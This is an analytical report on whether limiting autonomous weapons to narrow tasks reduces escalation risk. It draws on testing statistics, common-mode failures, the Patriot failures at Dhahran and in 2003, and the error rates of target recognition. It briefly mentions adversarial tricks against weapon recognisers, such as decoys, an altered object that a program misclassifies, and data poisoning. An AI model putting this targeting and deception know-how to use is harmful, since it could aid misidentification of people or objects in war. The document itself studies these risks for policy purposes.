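# Does limiting military AI to narrow capability reduce escalation risk?

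## What narrow military AI means and how weapons can cause escalation

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current wave of AI. The Israeli Harpy, a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives on radar transmitters, dates from the early 1990s. Some militaries, campaigners and researchers believe autonomous weapons are safer if engineers build each one for one limited task and keep it from becoming more capable or general. Critics reply that limited systems fail abruptly when conditions change, hit the wrong targets, and cost so little that armies will use them in large numbers.

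Much of the diplomacy on these weapons concerns harm to civilians. A separate worry is escalation, meaning an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. A weapon that hits the wrong ship during a war adds to the damage, but the same mistake during a tense standoff might start a war. Whether narrow design makes that less likely depends on what "narrow" means and on how a single strike can lead to a crisis.

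### Human control

US policy sorts weapons by what the operator does, whatever the sophistication of the software. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes three arrangements under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons:

- With a human "in the loop", a person selects the target, or a specific group of targets, and the weapon attacks only that. The Pentagon calls these weapons semi-autonomous. A missile that steers itself after launch belongs here, provided a person chose what it should hit.
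- With a human "on the loop", the weapon selects and attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it.
- With the human "out of the loop", the weapon selects and attacks by itself and no operator can intervene after launch.

A supervised weapon still counts as autonomous, because it attacks unless somebody stops it.

The boundaries are less tidy in the field. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the case of a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance flight spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander selected the formation, so the attack began as semi-autonomous. If the swarm now searches the area for single tanks, it is unclear whether anyone has selected those. (The directive is due for revision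 anyway: the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days from June to update it.)

The same hardware can also fall into more than one category. Anduril, an American defence company, markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and the drones can complete a whole mission unaided. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. Just Security notes that this requirement makes a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous by design and operating procedure.

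Diplomats have drawn the line differently. In early September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The chair of the expert group told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, not on its intended purpose or primary function, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. On that reading, an Altius might count as autonomous even while operators approve every strike. No treaty talks have followed so far, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to US and Russian opposition.

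### Four meanings of "narrow"

In the ordinary technical sense, narrow AI can perform only the tasks people have programmed or trained it to do. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, described all the AI systems of the time as narrow. One example was AlphaGo, a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go in 2016 but reportedly could not play well on a board of a different size. General AI would move flexibly between tasks and surroundings, as people do. The distinction is less sharp now because general-purpose models, such as large language models, do many tasks that nobody specifically built them for. These models are also part of the debate over weapons. In February 2026, the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell into a dispute that was partly about the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

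A weapon can be narrow in at least four ways, and a designer or commander can impose any one of these limits without the others:

- The range of tasks. One weapon only homes on radar signals. Another searches an area, ranks what it finds and coordinates with other drones.
- The types of target. A weapon attacks whatever matches its target profile, the set of sensor features that it treats as a target. The profile might cover a few models of radar, any armoured vehicle, or any human being.
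- The time and area of operation. Twenty minutes over open sea is a very different permission from a day over a city.
- Change after fielding. Engineers may freeze the software, or they may let it go on learning from what it meets in use. In the second case, the weapon that passed its tests is no longer quite the weapon in the air, and US rules call for testing it again.

The Harpy shows that a weapon can have a very narrow task and still select individual targets without human approval. Operators launch it into a designated area, which can be large or small. It orbits there, listens for radar emissions, compares each signal with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures, and dives when it finds a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy aborts its attack. Its target types are limited too, since a truck or a person emits no radar signal. But the operators don't need to know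 beforehand where any target is, and nobody approves the particular radar it destroys.

In June 2025, Ukraine sent camera-guided quadcopters against Russian airfields in Operation Spiderweb. Their software was broader than the Harpy's, since it could identify and prioritise targets through computer vision and adjust the flight path after the pilot lost the radio link. Human control was tighter, however, because operators still selected the final target groups by hand on their screens. Which weapon is more restricted therefore depends on whether we compare the range of tasks or how much a person decides.

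Cameras also make the limit on target types easier to loosen. The SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb, has a recognition mode that learns the features of chosen target types before a strike and then compares them with the image from its seeker. Its task stays the same between missions, but the targets it can attack depend on what its users load. A camera system also has to rely on visible features as evidence of the property that matters in law. For example, a vehicle's outline can suggest that it is a rocket launcher but can't prove it.

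In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, uses both Israeli weapons to distinguish the steps humans perform from those the weapon performs. Before launch, humans decide that a category of object is a lawful target, build the profile, and set how confident a match must be. After launch, the weapon gathers the sensor data, tests the match, and determines which individual object it hits. Sari points out that knowing mobile rocket launchers are military targets does not show that an object the sensor detects is a launcher and not an ice-cream van. Limiting a weapon to launchers still leaves that identification to the machine. This is consistent with the UN chair's reading of the new definition, under which a system that picks its own targets within a class set by humans is still autonomous. Narrow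 capability and human control are therefore separate properties, and a weapon can have either without the other.

### Four kinds of escalation

Accidental escalation begins with an event that nobody in charge intended. Suppose a radar-homing munition matches a neutral warship's radar to an entry in its library and hits the ship, and the ship's government retaliates.

Inadvertent escalation begins when leaders take a deliberate action but misjudge how the other side will interpret it. For example, a munition might work as intended and destroy a radar to clear a path for aircraft. If that radar also protected nuclear missile bases, the opponent may conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces has begun.

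In deliberate escalation, leaders knowingly raise the stakes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, US leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down an American reconnaissance plane over Cuba, but they changed their minds after the Soviets shot one down. Had they attacked, the escalation would have been deliberate. Scharre points out that an autonomous weapon is given its authority in advance, so one with the same orders would have attacked even after the leaders changed their minds. Such escalation is hard to classify because the leaders had chosen it earlier but no longer wanted it when it happened.

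Third-party escalation happens when an outsider sets two sides against each other. For example, an armed group could place a transmitter that imitates a hostile radar beside a neutral country's barracks and wait for a munition to home in on it. The neutral country would then have a grievance against whoever launched the munition.

### The case for narrow limits and the case against

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, makes the fullest legal case for limits. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, and banning any target profile that represents people. It also calls for limiting the targets of other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature" (missiles, tanks, military radars, warships),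 because these objects stay military. A civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be a lawful target then, but an ordinary bus again by the time a weapon reaches it.

Limits on time and place follow from the same reasoning. The ICRC holds that only humans can judge whether an attack is lawful. With an autonomous weapon, they must do so no later than activation, for every strike the weapon might make. This is at least conceivable if the weapon is limited to one kind of target, a small area and a short mission, but nobody can realistically do it for a weapon that may attack many kinds of target over a wide area for a long time.

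The ICRC is concerned with protecting people and ensuring compliance with law. Others extend the argument to war between states. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written to advise donors, lists growing complexity as one factor that raises the risk of accidents and escalation. In *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on these weapons, expects them to become less predictable as their AI improves. Once autonomous weapons fight each other, an enemy can exploit a predictable weapon, so each side has a reason to prefer machines that can improvise. The institute thinks the likely result is machines reacting to each other in ways that nobody foresaw and too fast for anyone to stop. Narrow limits would restrain that process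 because a simple weapon has fewer possible behaviours, testers can check a larger share of them, and commanders have a better idea of what it might hit.

Scharre, by contrast, treats narrowness as the source of the danger. Narrow systems suffer from brittleness, which means they perform well under expected conditions but fail suddenly outside them. A system with only one skill has nothing to fall back on when conditions differ from those it was trained on. War makes this worse, because enemies try to deceive sensors and because armed forces have almost no data from real wars to test against. Scharre compares armed forces with the self-driving car company Waymo, which by 2019 had driven more than 10 million miles on public roads and was simulating another 10 million every day.

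In 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system built only to detect missile launches falsely reported five American missiles on their way. It had picked up sunlight reflecting off cloud tops. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the system was malfunctioning. His wider understanding of the situation, which a narrow machine lacks, prevented disaster. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas argues more generally that systems that are not robust can malfunction in ways that could lead to miscalculation and escalation between states.

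In a 2018 white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government said that automated identification and selection of targets can let weapons hit military objectives more accurately and with less risk to civilians. If so, a rule that keeps recognition software simple could cause some of the mistakes its supporters want to avoid.

The remaining argument against narrow limits concerns cost. The Future of Life Institute estimates that a factory could make small anti-personnel drones for about $100 each. If delivery doubles that cost and half the drones fail, each death would cost $400, and 100,000 deaths would cost $40 million. The institute uses these figures to argue for a ban on such weapons, but critics of narrow limits can use them too, because the drones need not be versatile. A rule that only keeps weapons simple would still let armies buy hundreds of thousands of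 them.

### From engagements to crises

The two cases are partly about different quantities. One side mostly has in mind how often a weapon goes wrong and what it hits when it does. The other adds how many weapons there will be. A simple product keeps these apart:

*expected crises = number of engagements × chance that an engagement is unintended × chance that it hits something the opponent cares about × chance that the opponent responds by escalating*

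An engagement is one attack on one target, and each chance is calculated given that the previous step has happened. To illustrate the product with invented numbers, suppose an army carries out 1,000 engagements and 2% are unintended, which makes 20 mistakes. If 5% of those hit something the opponent cares about, there is one serious incident. If the opponent escalates after one in ten such incidents, the expected number of crises is 0.1. Now suppose a new weapon halves the error rate but is so cheap that the army carries out ten times as many engagements. If nothing else changes, the expected number of crises rises to 0.5.

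The number of engagements depends on the weapons' price, how many weapons one operator can run, and how willing leaders are to use force when none of their own soldiers are at risk.

An unintended engagement is an attack on a person or object that the operator did not mean to attack. This is harder to judge with autonomous weapons, because the operator never chose a particular object. Attacking an ice-cream van is plainly a mistake, but so is attacking a real air-defence radar that belongs to a neutral country, even though it fits the target profile. The chance of an unintended engagement depends on the target profile, how confident a match has to be, enemy deception, whether anyone can stop an attack in time, and distribution shift, which is the difference between the conditions a system was built or trained for and those it meets in use.

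Whether the mistake hits something the opponent cares about depends largely on what the weapon can reach, such as soldiers, civilians, a neutral ship, a command post, or nuclear forces. Limits on target types and area affect this most directly.

The opponent's response depends less on the weapon than on whether its government believes the strike was an accident, whether the two sides can talk quickly, and how tense things already were. Deaths also matter a great deal. Scharre warns that an incident that kills an adversary's troops could inflame the public so much that leaders find it hard to back down.

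The product fits accidental escalation best. It also covers deception by a third party, since an attack on a decoy is unintended. It leaves out deliberate escalation and inadvertent escalation, in which the weapon hits its intended target and the operators are the ones who misjudge. Because it gives an average, it also doesn't show how mistakes cluster. In a common-mode failure, one fault makes many identical systems fail in the same way at the same time. Twenty mistakes count the same in the second factor whether they happen over a year or in one afternoon, but a government hit twenty times in an afternoon is much less likely to believe the hits were accidents, which raises the last factor.

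## Whether a narrow weapon is easier to predict and test

Commanders need some idea of how likely a weapon is to hit the wrong thing before they launch it, and the case for narrow design rests largely on the belief that they can estimate this for a simple weapon. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) argued that operators control an autonomous system partly by predicting how it will behave where they use it and avoiding situations where it will fail. Trained operators can usually see how a simple system works, but they find it harder to foresee when more complex weapons will fail, even if failures are unlikely. Scharre concluded that the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable if operators use them only in limited, controlled settings.

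The argument is more about what operators know than how often weapons fail. Scharre argues that complex systems are not simply unpredictable, as is commonly thought, because they may behave safely under most conditions. But nobody can check every condition. Suppose one munition fails on every foggy day and never otherwise, and one day in twenty is foggy. Another fails one day in a hundred, for reasons nobody has found. If crews launch both every day, the second fails one-fifth as often. But a crew that knows about the fog can avoid every failure of the first by not launching it on foggy days.

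The Tomahawk cruise missile navigates by matching pictures from its camera with stored images of the ground. In a 2020 discussion published by Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues in *Policy Roundtable*, the engineer Missy Cummings called it highly accurate but unable to respond when the scene changes. Planners know about this limit and can allow for it. Scharre grants that more sophisticated systems are less brittle because they cope with a wider range of situations. However, their remaining limits are harder to find.

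In *AI and Autonomy in War*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, Lewis (2018) recommended treating narrow and general AI as separate risks. Fears of machines that turn on humanity concern general AI, which Lewis considered distant, if possible at all. Lewis saw narrow AI as a tool inside a chain of command, with more ordinary dangers such as attacks on civilians or friendly forces. Lewis accepted that narrow systems are brittle and proposed certifying each weapon only for settings in which it can tell lawful targets from everything else. For example, a machine may easily distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner but struggle to distinguish an insurgent without a uniform from a local person holding a gun for self-defence.

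Lewis's forecast about general AI has held up poorly. The recommendation to certify by setting has fared better because it applies however capable the software is, though it still depends on what tests can establish.

### The number of conditions

Suppose testers describe a weapon's surroundings with yes/no conditions, such as whether it is raining, whether the target is moving, and whether a second radar is transmitting. If the conditions are independent, *n* of them give 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations. Ten conditions give 1,024 combinations, and 20 give just over a million. Thirty give more than a billion, which would take 34 years to test at one per second.

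Each added condition doubles the number of combinations to test. If engineers can rule out ten conditions by confining a weapon to one task over open sea, they divide that number by 1,024. This is probably the best technical argument for narrow limits.

The size of the program also matters. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at 0.1 errors per 1,000 lines, the more than 20 million lines in the F-35 fighter would contain about 2,000 errors. NASA eliminated errors from the space shuttle's software, but that program had only about 500,000 lines, and Scharre thinks the same labour-intensive process would not be feasible for millions of lines.

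Counting every combination does exaggerate the difficulty of testing, because one or two conditions are enough to trigger many faults. Eight well-chosen tests can cover every pair of settings among 20 yes/no conditions. But no such set of tests can cover a condition that nobody listed. On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight American F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testing hadn't revealed how crossing it would affect the software. A narrow weapon has fewer conditions to list, but its designers can still miss one.

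### What a clean test record shows

Even a very simple weapon needs a great many trials before testers can call it reliable. Suppose it has an unknown failure rate *p* and testers run *n* independent trials. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we set that chance to 5%:

*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n*

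If the true failure rate were above 3/*n*, *n* tests without a failure would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper bound. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*.

A weapon that completes 100 trials without a failure might still fail 3% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a single failure. If one trial fails, they need about 47,000 in total. If every trial uses up a weapon, 30,000 trials cost $3 million for a $100 drone and $3 billion for a $100,000 missile. Simulation is cheaper, but then someone has to show that the simulation is realistic.

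Even that rate may be too high for weapons that armies use in bulk, since 100,000 engagements would still produce about ten unintended ones.

The formula requires the same number of trials however complex the weapon is, so a radar-homing munition and a drone that can do a dozen jobs both need 30,000 trials without a failure. Narrow limits help by reducing the number of settings in which testers must repeat those trials. If commanders want the same assurance for every combination of day or night, land or sea, and good or bad weather, testers must run 30,000 trials in each of eight settings, or 240,000 in total. A weapon restricted to daytime use at sea in good weather needs only 30,000.

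The bound also holds only if the test includes the conditions the weapon will meet, in the same proportions. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates this with a program that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A careful tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, while an equally careful tester who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. With Germany's actual mix of pets, the program's accuracy is 90.7%.

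Wiesbrock's remedy is to model how often each situation occurs where the system will be used, then draw test cases in those proportions. This seems workable for trains, his main example. In war, however, the enemy partly determines those proportions. If it learns that a weapon confuses camouflaged trucks with launchers, it may deploy more camouflaged trucks. Data are also scarce. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which deals with defence, warns that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect.

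### Narrow tasks and neural networks

A weapon with a very narrow task can still be opaque, depending on how it recognises targets. A program that matches radar signals can be easy to inspect. It might check a signal's frequency and pulse timing against stored values, within tolerances that an engineer has written down. If it accepts the wrong radar, the engineer can find the tolerance that let it through and tighten it.

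A neural network that recognises tanks contains no such list. Its designers show it many labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts its many internal numbers until the network labels as many of those pictures correctly as possible. Nobody knows what the individual numbers mean. Wiesbrock explains that when the network mistakes a bus for a tank, engineers cannot find the error in the code and correct it. They can retrain the network with more pictures of buses, but this may also change its answers to other pictures.

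The errors can also be unlike human ones. Scharre describes an experiment with image-recognition networks that generally recognised objects about as well as humans. Where people saw only static or wavy lines, the networks identified animals and other objects with more than 99.6% confidence. An operator who imagines how a person might misread a scene would not foresee such mistakes, however narrow the network's task.

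Engineers can sometimes replace testing with mathematical proof. In 2016, the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) stated in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* that nobody could produce formal proofs of how machine-learning systems behave. According to *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), researchers can now prove restricted properties, such as whether a network's answer stays the same under specified small changes to its input. Engineers still rely mainly on tests to assess a system's behaviour as a whole.

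Proving that a weapon behaves correctly requires an exact statement of what counts as correct. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes this need as common to most verification efforts. "Never attack outside these coordinates" and "stop searching after 20 minutes" are easy to specify, at least if the weapon's clock and navigation work. "Attack only tanks" is hard to specify for a weapon that recognises its targets with a camera and a neural network, because nobody can define a tank in terms of pixels. Engineers can therefore verify such a weapon's limits on time and area much more convincingly than its limits on target types.

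Recent tests show how much performance can depend on the setting. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO ran a classifier on 289 images of military vehicles cropped from three public videos from Ukraine. It was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The classifier was a general image model with no extra training on such vehicles, so these figures are weak evidence of how a purpose-built recogniser would perform, but they show why testers shouldn't rely on a single average.

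The team mainly wanted to find such weak spots automatically. Their method uses a model trained on both images and text, which places pictures with similar content close together. They subtract the average for each vehicle type so that the surroundings stand out, group the remaining patterns, and have a second model describe each group in a few words. If most errors fall in the group described as "snow", that suggests a weakness to the testers. The method picked out blur, snow and other faults that the researchers had added to photographs of dogs. With military vehicles, it grouped images by surroundings, but the descriptions overlapped, and Alblas and colleagues don't think the results justify fully automatic checking yet. The approach uses general-purpose models to look for the limits of narrower ones, so a ban on general models inside weapons need not stop testers from using them.

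Unfamiliar conditions don't always cause failure, though. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) compared fifty trained versions of a network that recognises targets in radar images. On average, they did very well on both simulated and measured images. Yet in one version, a check for unfamiliar inputs flagged 66% to 75% of a set of 1,345 images as outliers. A weapon that held fire whenever such a check flagged an image would probably have rejected many targets it could recognise. Good results under one change in conditions also don't guarantee good results under another. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of a military system trained mostly on desert terrain that may struggle in jungle, and stresses how hard it is to anticipate where a model will stop performing well.

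### Failures shared by identical weapons

The arithmetic so far covers a single weapon, but armies buy many copies, and the outcome then depends on whether the copies fail independently. Suppose 100 identical weapons each have a 1% chance of failing on a given mission. If the failures are independent, one weapon's failure doesn't change the chance that another fails. If the failures are purely common-mode, all 100 weapons share a fault, and there is a 1% chance that the mission contains the one condition that triggers it and makes them all fail together.

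| | Independent errors | One shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that none fail | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | less than 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | effectively zero | 1% |

The average is the same, but the risks are very different. With independent errors, somebody will probably see a failure on the first mission and can start looking for the cause. With a shared fault, the weapons will usually work perfectly for dozens of missions and then all fail at once. A long clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks, because 100 weapons flying the same mission don't provide 100 independent trials of a shared fault. They should count as closer to one trial in the 3/*n* rule.

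Real weapons fall between the two columns, since some faults come from a loose wire and others from the software. Scharre worries that every copy of the software has the same flaws. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment. The eight F-22s had different pilots, but they all failed at the same line on the map.

Backups don't necessarily help, because one event can disable them all. Scharre's example is the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. An earthquake cut its connection to the electricity grid, and then waves more than 40 feet high came over its 30-foot flood walls and knocked out 12 of its 13 backup generators.

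Narrowness does not prevent common-mode failure, which comes from making many copies, and an army is more likely to buy thousands of a cheap, simple weapon than of an expensive, versatile one. Mixing different seekers or software versions would spread the risk, but each new version would need its own tests. However, a fault in a radar-homing munition stays within that type of weapon, while a fault in a general-purpose model shared by several types could reach all of them.

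### Normal accidents and the Patriot at Dhahran

Some researchers doubt that testing can prevent serious accidents in certain systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. According to the theory, serious accidents are inevitable over a long enough period in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw and that trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in.

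At Three Mile Island, moisture from a leaky seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. The emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the indicator light that would have shown it. A relief valve then opened and stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and more than two hours to find the open one. Each fault was minor, and testing any single part would not have revealed their combined effect.

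Narrow design should reduce complexity, because a weapon with fewer functions has fewer parts that can interact, but it doesn't loosen coupling. A simple munition that dives on its target within seconds of finding it leaves operators no more time to intervene than a sophisticated one. A simple munition may also belong to a complex network of sensors, databases and launch orders.

Supporters of the rival view, high reliability theory, cite organisations such as aircraft carrier crews and air traffic control centres, which run hazardous systems with few accidents through training and constant attention to small errors. UNIDIR doubted that these habits would carry over to weapons that work largely out of their operators' sight. It added that safety competes with other aims. A commander might prefer radio silence to monitoring a weapon, and might not want it to be too predictable, because the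 enemy could then counter it more easily.

Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that both theories start too late, with systems already in use. Many of the decisions that matter for safety come years earlier, when officials write the requirements and contractors build the software. The US military has typically bought software in a fixed sequence, with operators trying it only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. In 1988, for example, the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, after the ship's crew reported that the climbing aircraft was descending. The ship's display didn't show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, a feature that an engineer with combat experience had pushed for in the 1970s.

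The failure of a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991 is a good test of these explanations. The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, and its software then used no machine learning. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the official investigation for Congress, traced the failure to how the computer kept time. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers. The software converted that count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next, but it used only 24 binary digits, so it lost about a ten-millionth of a second per tick. The error grew for as long as the system stayed on.

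After eight hours, the error was 0.0275 seconds, and the area where the radar looked for the missile had shifted by 55 metres. After about 20 hours, the shift was 137 metres and the target lay outside that area. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, and the shift had reached 687 metres. On 25 February the battery failed to track an incoming Iraqi Scud missile and never fired. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. This was a failure to defend rather than an unintended engagement, but its cause is relevant to any weapon with built-in limits.

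The designers had built the Patriot to fight Soviet aircraft in Europe, staying only a few hours in any one place. The error would hardly have mattered over four hours. Testers could have run 30,000 four-hour trials without a failure, but the 3/*n* bound from those trials would not have applied to a system that had been running for 100 hours. Every other Patriot with the same software had the same fault, which would appear if a crew left the system on long enough.

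On 11 February, two weeks before the attack, the Army received Israeli data on the fault, which showed that the search area had shifted by 20% after eight hours. At that rate, the shift would reach 50% after 20 hours, and the system could then no longer track a Scud. GAO found that Army officials never used the data to work this out, because they assumed that no crew would run a battery for that long. They released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long that was. Turning the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

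Ding concludes that the accident was not "normal" in Perrow's sense, since specialists understood the cause and already had a fix. Ding blames them for not prioritizing the fix, whereas Army officials told GAO that wartime transport had delayed it. Both accounts may be true, but neither explains why the warning left out the number of hours. Dhahran shows that a preventable failure in a system this complex can look inevitable to outsiders. It doesn't refute normal accident theory, which is about failures that nobody could have foreseen. The theory is also hard to test, because it predicts that an accident will happen but not when.

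Ding's evidence also has limits. His cases are all American, and most of them have several overlapping causes. His one success story is the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers worked closely with its users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. But the airlift lasted only 17 days, and the software scheduled flights rather than aiming weapons.

Ding's remedy, to revise software often and involve operators from the start, also conflicts with freezing a weapon's software after fielding. The Army modified the Patriot's software six times during the Gulf conflict, and a strict freeze would have blocked the correction for the clock. But each revised version has a shorter test record than the one it replaces.

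## How narrow target recognition goes wrong, and whether broader models do better

At Dhahran, a Patriot battery failed to fire at a missile it should have stopped. Firing at the wrong target is more likely to start a crisis, and the error that causes it can occur at any point between the sensor and the strike.

### From signal to attack

A weapon that recognises its own targets starts with a raw signal, such as light on a camera chip, a radar echo or another radar's transmission. Its software first searches the signal for possible objects, a step engineers call detection. It then compares each candidate with the target profile and gives the match a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. If the score exceeds a threshold that people set before launch, the weapon attacks.

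Detection can fail when an object is small, far away or partly hidden. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that finds targets in detailed radar images, lists further problems with these images: grainy noise, enemy jamming, and layover, in which the top of a tall object appears shifted towards the radar. Usually the weapon misses its target, but the same effects can make a shed look like a possible target.

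The comparison with the profile can go wrong when the view is unusual. In the discussion that Horowitz and colleagues published, Cummings described a vision program that misclassified ordinary road vehicles in odd poses as a punching bag, a parachute or a bobsled. The profile can also lack the feature that matters. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) sorts military vehicles into 18 types, including the T-62, T-72 and T-90 tanks. But both Russia and Ukraine use the T-72, so software that recognised every T-72 still wouldn't identify which side each one belonged to.

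A confidence score of 0.95 means that the object strongly resembles the targets in the training data. People easily misread it as a 95% chance that the object is a target, but that reading is justified only if engineers have checked the scores against results in similar conditions. The networks that classified static as animals also gave very high scores.

If commanders raise the threshold, the weapon attacks fewer wrong objects but misses more targets. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, ran several detection programs on the same aerial images. One program was right in 93% of its detections but found only 2% of the objects, while another found 25% of the objects but was wrong in more than two-thirds of its detections.

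A weapon can hit the wrong thing even after a correct decision, because the target may move away while the weapon is in flight, or the weapon's seeker may lock on to something else nearby.

### The same weapon in different places

Suppose a recogniser finds 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of other objects. The share of its attacks that are mistaken depends on where an army uses it. The table shows the results if it examines 1,000 objects and attacks everything it flags.

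| | No targets | Few targets | Many targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets among the 1,000 objects | 0 | 10 | 200 |
| Targets attacked | 0 | 9.5 | 190 |
| Other objects attacked | 10 | 9.9 | 8 |
| Share of attacks that are wrong | 100% | 51% | 4% |

With 10 targets, there are 990 other objects, and 1% of those is 9.9. The weapon therefore attacks slightly more wrong objects than right ones. With 200 targets, the correct attacks far outnumber the mistakes. In general, if *t* is the share of objects that are targets, *s* the share of targets that the weapon finds and *f* the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, then:

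*share of attacks that are wrong = f(1 − t) / (st + f(1 − t))*

The weapon and its software are identical in all three columns. A narrow weapon that is safe enough against an armoured formation can be too dangerous to use on a road with a few military trucks among hundreds of civilian ones. The first column matters most for escalation because, in a standoff before any fighting, there may be nothing in the area that the operators want to attack, in which case every attack is a mistake.

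The number of wrong attacks hardly changes across the table, though, because it depends on how many other objects the weapon examines. Limiting the area the weapon searches can reduce that number directly. If it searches a patch of sea with ten enemy warships and ten other vessels, it will make an average of 0.1 wrong attacks, and about 1% of its attacks will be wrong. A wrong attack could still hit a neutral warship.

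Better recognition also helps, but the improvement has to be large. If 10 of 1,000 objects are targets, keeping wrong attacks below 5% of all attacks means the weapon can wrongly flag only about one in 2,000 non-targets. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to test the weapon on about 6,000 non-targets and get no false flags to show that rate.

They would also have to say whether the rate applies to each object or to each look. A loitering munition may examine the same truck many times. If each look has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging the truck as a target and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one wrong flag in ten looks is 9.6%.

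### Changed conditions and deliberate deception

The 95% and 1% figures come from test conditions, and both can change when real conditions differ, a problem called distribution shift. In the field, crews cover tanks with nets and metal cages, smoke hides part of the outline, and burned-out trucks line the roads. If the false-flag rate rises from 1% to 3% in the case with 10 targets, the weapon makes about 30 wrong attacks, three-quarters of its total. It gives no warning of this unless it has a built-in check for unfamiliar conditions, and such checks can also fail.

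An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the weapon does worst. It can hide its real targets or build decoys. If it adds 50 decoys that pass as easily as real targets, the weapon will attack about 47 of them. Most of those attacks only waste munitions. Somebody making a protected object look like a target is much more dangerous. Horowitz and colleagues mention a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that altered a model turtle so that a vision program reliably classified it as a rifle. They also warn of data poisoning, in which an enemy slips misleading examples into the weapon's training data.

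Fewer tricks work against a weapon with narrow target recognition, but the ones that do may cost very little. A painted truck cannot fool a munition that responds only to radar signals, but a cheap transmitter might. A recogniser that checks shape, heat and movement together costs more to fool, although each extra sensor gives the enemy something else to attack.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

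During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot performed well in its main role, stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US secretary of defense, found that Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting. It judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. The Patriots had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars much as the Harpy does. They also shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people.

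The first was a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer recognised missiles partly by how they flew and partly by their failure to answer the coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft are expected to answer, known as identification friend or foe (IFF). Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they had to cover the many different models available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent.

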